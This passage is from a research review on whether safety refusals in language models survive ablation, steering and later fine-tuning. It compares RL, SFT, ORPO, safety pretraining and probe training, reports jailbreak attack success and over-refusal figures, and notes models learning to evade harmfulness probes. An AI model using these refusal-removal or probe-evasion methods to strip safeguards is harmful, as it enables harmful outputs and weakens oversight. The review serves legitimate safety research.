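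Their other experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the training data rather than the algorithm. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's results. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence did even better than RL.

In these experiments, RL preserved abilities that the model already had before RL. A refusal learned through RL is new behaviour, and whether it survives depends on the outsider's later training, so these results don't show that behaviour learned through RL is hard to overwrite. If the forgetting result carries over, an edit that changes the model more on the edit's own task should do more damage to earlier behaviour, regardless of how the model learned it.

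Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested the relevant order, RL followed by other training, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 56.6% to 73.0%. SFT on programming examples then reduced it to 42.3%, well below its original score. They also used GRPO to make several models safer, then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems. The safety scores fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions.

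Their explanation concerns how quickly the reward drops around the trained model. If later training moves the model by a KL divergence of at most ρ, the lowest average reward it can reach is approximately

E[r] − √(2ρ Var(r))

where r is the reward and Var(r) its variance. Suppose one model earns 0.9 on every answer, and another earns 1 on 90% of answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9. With ρ = 0.02, the first stays at 0.9, but the second has a variance of 0.09 and could fall to 0.84. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore modified GRPO to give more weight to low-reward answers. A model trained this way also scored 73.0% in mathematics, but it kept 64.5% after the programming examples. Two models can both learn through RL, reach the same score and still differ greatly in durability.

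### Alignment as a stretched spring

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models tend to return to their pre-training behaviour, which it calls elasticity. It defines alignment as elastic if a simple operation can return the model close to its earlier behaviour with far less data than the alignment used. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is the tendency of a more strongly aligned model to return to its original behaviour faster.

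Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small later dataset. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As D₃ grows, both get worse, at rates related by

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where l = |D₃|/|D₂|, k = |D₁|/|D₂|, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end: under the same force, the weaker spring stretches more.

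The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, and it assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution. It also has no term for the training method, and it is unclear what would count as the size of D₂ in RL, where the model generates its own training text.

Ji and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in all their experiments. They trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance near the pre-trained state. The rebound away from safety was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

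These results only partly fit the spring picture. A larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring and stretch less, but the models trained on more safe examples lost more of their safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that larger models kept more of their safety, while Ji and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different alignment methods and different later data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

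Elasticity could make refusals learned through RL either easier or harder to remove. A model that stays near its starting point has less distance to return, but it may also return more slowly if rebound is strongest far from the pre-trained state. Reversion also depends on the later training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples that differ most from the aligned model's predictions cause most of the reversion. Two fine-tuning datasets of the same size may therefore weaken refusals by very different amounts.

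### What each side should expect to see

If reasoned refusals are more durable, a model that learned them through RL should need more fine-tuning examples to lose them than a model that refuses equally often but learned from stock refusals. It should also refuse more often after ablation when both models have lost the same amount of ability. These differences should shrink when users switch off the chain of thought. When the edited model still refuses, the refusal should tend to form during the chain of thought rather than at the end of the prompt.

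If RL makes only small changes for fine-tuning to undo, the RL-trained model should do no better in these comparisons, and perhaps worse. Its refusals should drop steeply over the first few fine-tuning examples, then level off as the model approaches its behaviour before safety training. If the important factor is training on a model's own outputs, SFT on self-written refusals should produce refusals that last about as long as those from RL.

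Elasticity also predicts that fine-tuning a model's political answers towards positions common in its pre-training text will need fewer examples than fine-tuning them away from those positions, whether the developer used SFT or RL.

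## Experiments that vary how refusal was trained

Testing these predictions requires models that differ only in how they learned to refuse, and released models usually differ in other ways too. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) found that the type of safety training helped to predict how many refusals abliteration would remove from 24 released models, but those models also came from ten developers and ranged from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. A few research groups have instead trained or compared closely related models. None of them compared SFT with large-scale RL, but their results narrow down what such a comparison would have to control for.

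### Three ways to teach the same models to refuse

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest to a fair test so far. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods on each. One was plain SFT. Another was SFT with reasoning chains. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of why each request was safe or harmful, and the model learned to produce the explanation before the answer.

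The last method was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. If π is the model's probability for an answer, averaged over its tokens, the odds of that answer are π/(1 − π). ORPO adds to the usual SFT loss a penalty proportional to

−ln σ( ln [ odds(good answer) / odds(bad answer) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.2 and a harmful answer 0.5. The odds are 0.25 and 1, and the penalty is 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, the penalty falls to 0.22. ORPO therefore pushes harmful answers down as well as pushing refusals up, as RL does, but it takes both from a fixed dataset, whereas in RL the model writes them.

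Of the three methods, plain SFT uses neither preferences nor reasoning, and the other two each add one. None combines both, which would be closer to the safety training of gpt-oss than any of the three. Nguyen and colleagues left that combination for future work because it would also need chains of thought for the harmful answers, which well-aligned models often refuse to write. They also excluded every method in which the model generates its own training data, arguing that changing data and rewards would spoil the matched comparison, so the experiment includes no RL on the model's own outputs.

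The training data also differed. Both SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary harmless instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needed pairs of answers, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 BeaverTails prompts for it. Its training data therefore probably contained a much higher proportion of safety examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

The researchers tested each model on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, some direct and some disguised. They measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

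| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning chains | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning chains | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
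| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3, before training | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3, SFT with reasoning chains | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Compared with plain SFT, reasoning chains reduced over-refusal in every model, most of all in Gemma. They also made Llama and Gemma much harder to attack with StrongREJECT prompts, but helped far less against WildJailbreak, where they made no clear difference in Qwen3. The Qwen3 rows need some caution because the model may already have had some safety training. Nguyen and colleagues say that they started from base models, yet they describe Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode, and it resisted attacks better than the other two before they trained it.

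The table shows how well each method taught refusal, as tested with prompts. It doesn't show how long the refusals last once someone edits the weights, and even a model that resists disguised requests may then lose its refusals quickly.

### A separate direction for reasoned refusals

The internal measurements are more relevant to editing. Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction for every trained model. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning chains.

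They also measured how strong the direction was in each layer. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so they divided the difference between the two groups' mean activations by the average size of the activations in that layer. After plain SFT or ORPO, the strength peaked between layers 22 and 27 of Llama's 32 layers and then declined. In Qwen3, which has 36 layers, it peaked between layers 22 and 30. After SFT with reasoning chains, it rose gradually through both networks, without a sharp peak. Gemma's pattern was less regular, with one cluster of strong layers in the middle of the network and another near the end.

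Nguyen and colleagues attribute the separate direction to the reasoning chains because it appeared in three different architectures. They do not establish how the chains produce it, but Labunets's account of monotonous refusals suggests one possibility. In plain SFT, nearly every refusal opens with the same few words, so the model has to decide whether to refuse by the first token of the answer. The printed examples of reasoned answers usually open by describing the question, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The first token then reveals little about the decision, so training is less likely to build a strong early signal for it. This can't be the whole explanation for Llama, which often refused direct harmful requests without writing a chain.

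Anyone who ablates a model computes the refusal direction from that model, so a direction that differs from a plainly trained counterpart's is not necessarily harder to remove. The gradual rise of the signal could matter more, because an edit to a few middle layers might miss much of a signal that is spread across the network. An edit to every layer would not have this problem.

### What steering did to each model

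Nguyen and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α r̂

A positive α pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative α towards complying. The models also answered 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions as a check for damage.

At the strongest setting tested, Llama's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 0% after plain SFT, from 28.5% to 0% after ORPO and from 31.5% to 4.0% after SFT with reasoning chains. The researchers suggest that safety and factual recall share some components in this model.

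Gemma kept its accuracy throughout. Steering towards refusal cut attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% in the Gemma version with reasoning chains, but only from 43.2% to 35.2% in the plain SFT version. In Qwen3, steering had the larger effect on the plain SFT version, where attack success fell from 32.8% to 5.6% but the model lost half its accuracy. In the version with reasoning chains, attack success fell only from 32.4% to 30.8%. Because reasoned refusals were easier to strengthen than plain ones in Gemma but harder in Qwen3, it is difficult to draw any rule about reasoning from the steering results.

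Steering away from refusal is the more relevant test for re-alignment, but Nguyen and colleagues report it for only two of the nine trained models, as a remedy for over-refusal. In Gemma with ORPO, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4% while attack success rose by less than a percentage point. In Qwen3 with plain SFT, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0% and attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. They did not steer any of the reasoning-chain models towards compliance, and they did not ablate or further fine-tune any model. The steering figures come from single runs, and the attack success rates are based on 250 prompts. When they ran one Gemma model twice under the same conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

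This experiment supports only fairly modest conclusions about large-scale RL. Training on explanations, even short ones written by another model, changes how a network represents refusal. RL that rewards much longer chains of thought may well change it too, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether refusal would then be harder to remove.

### Safety learned before fine-tuning

The durability of refusal may also depend on the model's pretraining data. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this with versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that an earlier project had trained on different data. One version was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten to be cautionary or educational, and some of these also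 included tags marking harmful content, dialogues containing refusals, or both.

Agnihotri and colleagues gave every version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation, and had GPT-5 classify the answers. The version trained with all of the measures lost the fewest refusals. Versions trained on rewritten text plus either tags or refusal dialogues also kept their refusals fairly well. The version trained on rewritten text without tags or refusal dialogues refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterward, so a high initial refusal rate did not reliably predict durability.

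The researchers conclude that safety training based on refusals alone is the most fragile, but their comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, because none of the safety-pretraining versions had refusal dialogues without the other measures. Their edit is also odd. As they describe it, they subtracted each group's mean from its activations and then took the direction in which the remaining activations varied most. This removes the difference between the means, which normally defines the refusal direction. For example, if the harmful and harmless means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), both become (0, 0). The edit still reduced refusals in several models, so either it affected something relevant or the code differs from the description, but it may have been weaker than standard ablation. That could help explain why Qwen3-14B, which they tested for comparison, lost no refusals.

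The study used only 50 prompts and reports no error bars. With that sample size, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. The study also varied only the training data, so its evidence about RL is indirect. It shows that two models can respond differently to the same edit because of their pre-training.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) supports that point with a cleaner design. Its experiments trained copies of a model on either web text or safety text for the final 500 million tokens of pre-training, then put them through the same SFT and the same DPO. Erosion was measured as the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO. Copies trained on safety text lost less, even though they did not consistently refuse more often after SFT. When GRPO on an arithmetic game replaced DPO, the safety-text copy again lost less, starting with a refusal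 rate no higher than the other copy's and finishing well above it. Here RL came after SFT and eroded refusals that SFT had taught. Matching two models on refusal rate is evidently not enough to ensure that later training erodes their refusals equally if their earlier training differed.

### Safety learned through RL, then trained on something else

Sabbaghi and colleagues did use RL to teach safety. They applied GRPO to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models with weak safeguards, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt the reward was

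r = 1 − (s₁ + s₂)/2

where s₁ and s₂ are harmfulness scores from two automatic judges. A separate reward for helpful answers to the harmless prompts discouraged the models from refusing everything.

Models that had learned safety through RL became less safe after later fine-tuning on mathematics problems or general instructions, and after RL for helpfulness, although none of this training aimed to make them less safe. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems reduced Mistral's safety more than Qwen's. After RL for helpfulness, the models gave longer and more detailed answers, including to harmful requests.

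Their more durable variant of GRPO replaces the average reward with

−λ ln E[e^(−r/λ)]

A small λ gives bad answers more weight, and a very large λ reduces the objective to the ordinary average. With λ = 0.2, the consistent model from the earlier example, which earns 0.9 on every answer, scores 0.9, but the erratic model with the same average scores 0.45. Models trained on this objective kept more of their safety during later fine-tuning and learned the new task just as well. On the mathematics problems, Mistral improved from 48.4% to 55.5% when it had first been trained with ordinary GRPO, and from 48.7% to 56.2% when it had first been trained with the variant. When the later training was RL for helpfulness, the safer models ended up somewhat less helpful.

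A smaller result from Sabbaghi and colleagues bears on the argument that RL changes a model too little for the changes to last. They varied how far the safety training could move a model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Within the range that left helpfulness intact, models that moved further kept more of their safety afterwards. Large-scale RL might therefore produce more durable safety than a short run, if it moves the model further. But they observed this with their own variant of GRPO, and only over the modest distances that a short run covers.

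The experiment did not use SFT to teach the same models the same safety behavior, so it cannot show whether SFT would have done worse. It compares the results with safety-trained Llama models, which other developers trained with other methods. The training was also much smaller in scale than for a reasoning model, with two or three passes over 2,000 prompts, and the models were ordinary chat models that did not reason at length before answering.

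### Opposite rankings under two edits

Each of these experiments measures durability against one kind of later change, or measures it only indirectly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows why that is risky. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, here to detect harmful content. The researchers started with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had ablated. At each training step, the model wrote answers, the probes scored its activations, and training pushed those activations towards what the probes classed as harmless. The researchers kept updating the probes because otherwise the model learned to evade them while still giving harmful answers.

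This resembles RL in that the model learns from its own outputs, but the training signal comes from inside the network rather than from a judge scoring the finished text.

The researchers then tested probe-trained models and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct in two ways, by ablation and by further fine-tuning on 400 conversations. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more harmful answers. The probe-trained model in the table learned from 16 probes at once. Its two starting scores differ slightly because the tests used different versions of the automatic judge.

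| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| After ablation | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless conversations | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| After fine-tuning with 20% harmful conversations | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| After fine-tuning on harmful conversations only | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Probe training was far more durable than Llama's conventional safety training under ablation but far less durable under harmless fine-tuning, so either test alone would give a misleading comparison. Llama's safety training held up under harmless data, but 80 harmful conversations among the 400 were enough to undo it.

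The probe-trained models' resistance to ablation is less impressive than it looks. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they tended to misread the request as something innocent or to produce broken text. One answered a question about explosives with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The ablation program searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals, and these models had almost none to remove.

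The researchers suggest that the collapse under harmless fine-tuning happened because probe training had added only a small update to a model that otherwise complied with harmful requests, so any further training could override it. They have not tested this explanation. If they are right, the amount of safety training matters at least as much as the kind. That would be encouraging for large-scale RL, but less so for a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose safety rewards applied only in the last 400 steps.

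### The missing experiment

Researchers have already done most of the groundwork for directly testing whether the training method affects how durable refusal is. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained SFT, DPO and RL versions to compare how well each balanced safety against needless refusal. *Beyond SFT* (2025) examined SFT and RL as safety training for reasoning models and found that SFT helped a distilled R1 model considerably but barely helped a model from another family. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared two reasoning models with the same architecture, pre-training and amount of safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give the safest useful answer. This is a good precedent for holding everything else fixed, but a durability test would vary the method of safety training instead of its goal.

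The test would start from one base model. It would first receive the same RL for correct answers in every version, so that all versions write long chains of thought, and would learn to refuse only after that. At least four versions would be useful:

| Version | How it learns to refuse | What a difference from the RL version could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| RL | It writes its own reasoning and answers, and a judge rewards safe ones | – |
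| Ordinary SFT | It imitates refusals from another source | Wording, unfamiliar text or the training method |
| SFT on its own text | It imitates the best of its own earlier refusals | Wording or the training method |
| SFT on the RL version's text | It imitates the reasoning and refusals that RL produced | Mainly the training method |

The last two rows are included because wording alone can have a large effect. The Qwen2.5-7B results from the SFT experiments by Zhang and colleagues also show why the versions should refuse equally often before anyone edits them. After safety training with stock refusals, 49.3% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful, and later harmless fine-tuning raised this to 74.8%. With answers written for each request, the share rose from 28.8% to 58.7%. The stock refusals look more durable because the harmful share rose by fewer percentage points (26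 against 30). But if no harmful answers became safe, the model kept 50% of its safe answers with stock refusals and 58% with the request-specific ones, which makes the stock refusals look less durable. The two measures could not disagree if both versions had started with the same share of harmful answers.

Versions with the same average refusal rate can still differ in margin. One might refuse every prompt 90% of the time, while another always refuses nine prompts in ten and never refuses the tenth. The researchers would therefore need to sample several answers to each prompt before editing and compare how refusal rates are distributed across prompts. They would also need to match the versions on how often they refuse harmless prompts, since a model that refuses nearly everything can lose more refusals before it starts answering harmful ones.

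Every version would then undergo the same edits. Given the results with probes, these should include fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data, and ablation with the same search budget. The versions should be compared at equal loss of ability, including on long reasoning problems, and with the chain of thought both on and off. Fifty prompts are too few to detect gaps of the size that seem plausible. Distinguishing a residual refusal rate of 40% from one of 50% takes roughly 385 prompts per version at the usual statistical thresholds, or somewhat fewer if all versions answer the same prompts. Each method would also need several training runs, because runs of the same method can differ.

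Finally, the experiments would have to vary the amount of safety RL, because a result from 2,000 prompts might not hold for a developer's full training run. There would be some reason to expect large-scale RL to produce lasting refusals if the RL version's advantage grew as its safety training increased from thousands of prompts to tens of thousands, and the SFT versions did not improve similarly with the same increase in data.

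## Experiments that ablate refusal inside reasoning models

Nobody has yet run that comparison, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments that edit released reasoning models and observe when they stop refusing. Yamaguchi and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Of these, only gpt-oss-20b has documented safety RL. Yang and colleagues edited only R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they separated the effect of its activations from that of its written reasoning.

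### How much depends on the chain of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much the chain of thought affects refusals by comparing the spread of scores with and without a fixed chain. They used up to 25 answers to each prompt, five from each of five chains. Because gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of the 1,946 prompts they had collected from existing test sets, they added 500 borderline ones.

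A judge model then scored every answer:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it didn't, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores lower than a detailed one, even if neither is a refusal. The judge saw only the prompt and the final answer. It was itself a copy of gpt-oss-20b, though its scores on 200 sample answers were similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

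Fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation in all four models:

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would occur even if the chain had no influence. If one of a prompt's 25 answers happens to score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 across all 25 answers but averages 0.08 within the five chains. That one odd answer isn't evidence that its chain had any influence, yet only 41% of the spread remains. This example is rather extreme, and in gpt-oss-20b only 7% remained, which chance can't explain. The R1 distills kept about half of their spread, so chance may explain part of their fall. Individual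 prompts give clearer evidence, because every model had some prompts for which certain chains consistently led to refusal and others consistently led to compliance.

When a model refuses a prompt every time, this method can't locate the decision to refuse. The decision may come before the chain of thought begins, or every chain may lead to refusal.

### Where in the chain a refusal forms

To find the point at which a chain settles the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from research on mathematical reasoning. They split a chain into sentences and had the model write ten continuations from the prompt alone, ten from the prompt plus the first sentence, ten from the prompt plus the first two, and so on. If the ten continuations from a given point get similar scores, the text so far has settled the outcome. They did this for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using 32 prompts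 for each model on which different chains had led to opposite outcomes.

In the distilled model, the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain and stayed low, and the first sentence often determined the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, the spread shrank gradually over the whole chain.

The researchers then gave the distilled model various opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations from each. Small differences in wording had large effects. For one prompt, the average score was 0.98 when the model began by trying to work out how a person might do the task, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. Across the six prompts in the printed examples, all nine openings that describe someone as asking for something led to average scores of 0.07 or less. Openings that simply took up the task mostly scored higher, up to 0.99, but varied widely.

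The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the nine openings scored at most 0.15. The researchers suggest that both models learned these associations from R1, but they did not test R1 or a model distilled from a different teacher. If they are right, distillation reproduced something like the shallow alignment Qi and colleagues found in chat models, but the outcome depends on the first sentence of the chain of thought rather than the first few tokens of the answer.

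The contrast with gpt-oss-20b fits what deliberative alignment is meant to do, but the two models differ in size as well as training. The test prompts also differed, because each model needed prompts that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The printed examples for the distilled model are requests for plainly harmful or deceptive content. Those for gpt-oss-20b are milder, including help with a post arguing one side of a political question, and such borderline requests may take longer to judge.

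Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, report what looks like the opposite pattern in R1 distills. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations, then applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the chain and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop.

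Both findings can be true, because resampling measures what the model eventually does and the probe measures a signal in its activations. The opening sentence may commit a model to answering while its activations still represent the request as harmful. This is more likely because the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may detect harmfulness as much as an intention to refuse.

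The last tokens still have some causal influence. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and Yin and colleagues found some that lowered the probe's refusal score at the end of the chain. Weakening about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in poorly aligned models. So an early sentence can make an outcome very likely, but the outcome can still change later.

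### What ablation removed

For the ablation experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues used three quarters of the 1,946 prompts to compute two refusal directions for each model. They computed the prompt direction from activations at the few formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the chain of thought, and the chain direction from the average activation over the whole chain. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

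Whichever direction they used, the researchers removed it at every layer and every token, so the edited model wrote a new chain as well as a new answer. They then tested it on the remaining 487 prompts, counting a prompt as refused if the scores of its answers averaged below 0.4:

| Model | Refused before ablation | Refused after ablating the prompt direction | Refused after ablating the chain direction |
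|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Ablating the chain-of-thought direction left fewer refusals than ablating the other direction in every model, and the difference was largest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This doesn't show that refusals form in the chain of thought, because both ablations act on the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.

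The models started from very different refusal rates, so it also helps to compare the share of original refusals that survived. Assuming the edited models refused only prompts they had refused before, ablating the chain direction left 1% of the original refusals in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 13% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 12.5% in Qwen3-8B and 4% in gpt-oss-20b. Thus gpt-oss-20b, the only one of the four with documented safety RL, lost a larger share of its refusals than two of the three distilled models. But it had refused many borderline prompts that the others answered, and those refusals may have been easier to remove.

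### Refusals that the count misses

Despite these large falls, Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. Their reasons become clearer from the 24 held-out prompts that all four models had always refused. The table gives the average score after each edit, where 1 is full compliance, and the share of outputs that never reached a final answer within the token limit:

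| Model | Mean score, chain direction | Unfinished | Mean score, prompt direction | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 2.6% | 0.29 | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 2.4% | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.52 | 4.1% | 0.56 | 39.9% |

For Qwen3-8B and the chain direction, the mean score was 0.50 and the standard deviation was 0.48. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of m can have a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 here, and they reach it only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. The model's scores were therefore mostly near 0 or 1, so roughly half of its outputs still gave the user little or nothing, rather than all of them being half-hearted answers.

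This doesn't show in the 487-prompt results for two reasons. A prompt that the edited model refuses half the time and answers fully the other half averages 0.5, so it doesn't count as refused. The hardest prompts are also a small part of the test. The 3.5% refusal rate for gpt-oss-20b amounts to 17 prompts, which could include most of the 24 hardest.

Unfinished outputs also make the mean scores harder to interpret, because the researchers scored them 0, the same as refusals, to avoid exaggerating the success of the edit. In most cases this changed little. But when they ablated the prompt direction in gpt-oss-20b, about 40% of its outputs on the hardest prompts were unfinished, some stuck in thinking loops and others gibberish. Dividing the mean score of 0.562 by the fraction of outputs that finished, 0.601, gives an average of 0.94 for finished outputs, so the model complied almost fully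 whenever it reached an answer. The same calculation for the chain direction gives 0.54. Although the two edits have nearly the same mean score, ablating the chain direction left many refusals in place, while ablating the prompt direction removed them but often broke the model.

The researchers used a small part of the held-out prompts to choose the layer from which to take each direction, picking the one that gave the most compliance while still producing mostly complete and coherent outputs. This probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on entirely new prompts.

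### Whether chat models are easier to edit

Yamaguchi and colleagues did not apply their test to any chat models, so their comparison with those models is indirect. They rely on the earlier results in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which used different prompts, shorter outputs and different measures of success.

Those earlier results were also more mixed than one would expect if a single direction controlled refusal. On 159 harmful requests, the permanent weight edit led to harmful answers 74.8% to 84.3% of the time in three Qwen chat models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 79.9% without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) but only 22.6% with it. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 62.9% without the system prompt and 4.4% with it. The edited reasoning models seem to comply less reliably than the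 chat models where the edit worked best, but not less reliably than those where it worked worst.

Newer chat models also vary in how much they refuse after ablation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated one direction in each of three chat models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. This edit changed the weights of a single layer, so it was milder than the one Yamaguchi and colleagues used. Even so, its effects differed greatly across three models that don't write long chains of thought, so a reasoning model that still refuses some requests after ablation is not unusual by comparison.

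A fair test would apply the same edit to a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B are such a pair. In the published results, ablation removed almost all refusals from the reasoning model but only about half from the chat model, the opposite of what the general verdict would suggest. However, the edits and prompts differed too much to draw a firm conclusion. Even a matched test would not isolate the effect of the chain of thought, because the two models also learned to refuse from different data.

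### The cost to reasoning

The evidence for a loss of ability is somewhat stronger. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the models on three harmless reasoning benchmarks before and after ablating the chain direction: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. A typical drop would lower a score of 60% to between 42% and 57%.

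None of these falls is necessarily convincing on its own. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the standard error for a model that solves 60% of them is about 9 percentage points. The falls are more convincing together, because if the edit had no effect and the 12 results were independent, ten or more would fall about 2% of the time. The results are not fully independent, since each model has a score on all three tests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

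The cause is less certain. The researchers suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general abilities in reasoning models. Alternatively, long chains of thought may magnify small errors, so an edit that hardly affects a short answer does more harm over thousands of tokens. Removing random directions of similar size would help tell these explanations apart. If that did as much damage, the problem would be any change to the activations, not the loss of the refusal direction in particular. The published scores also don't separate wrong answers from chains that never reached an answer.

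Part of the difference from chat models may come from how researchers selected the direction. In the original chat-model experiments, they favoured directions that changed the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for compliance and for complete, coherent outputs, criteria that don't directly protect accuracy in mathematics. A more careful selection might have reduced the losses.

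Ablating refusal can also impair other abilities in a chat model. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgement with 48 short scenarios and included random directions as a control. Ablating the refusal direction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. The same kind of edit caused no loss in OLMo-3-7B.

### Conflicting results on gpt-oss

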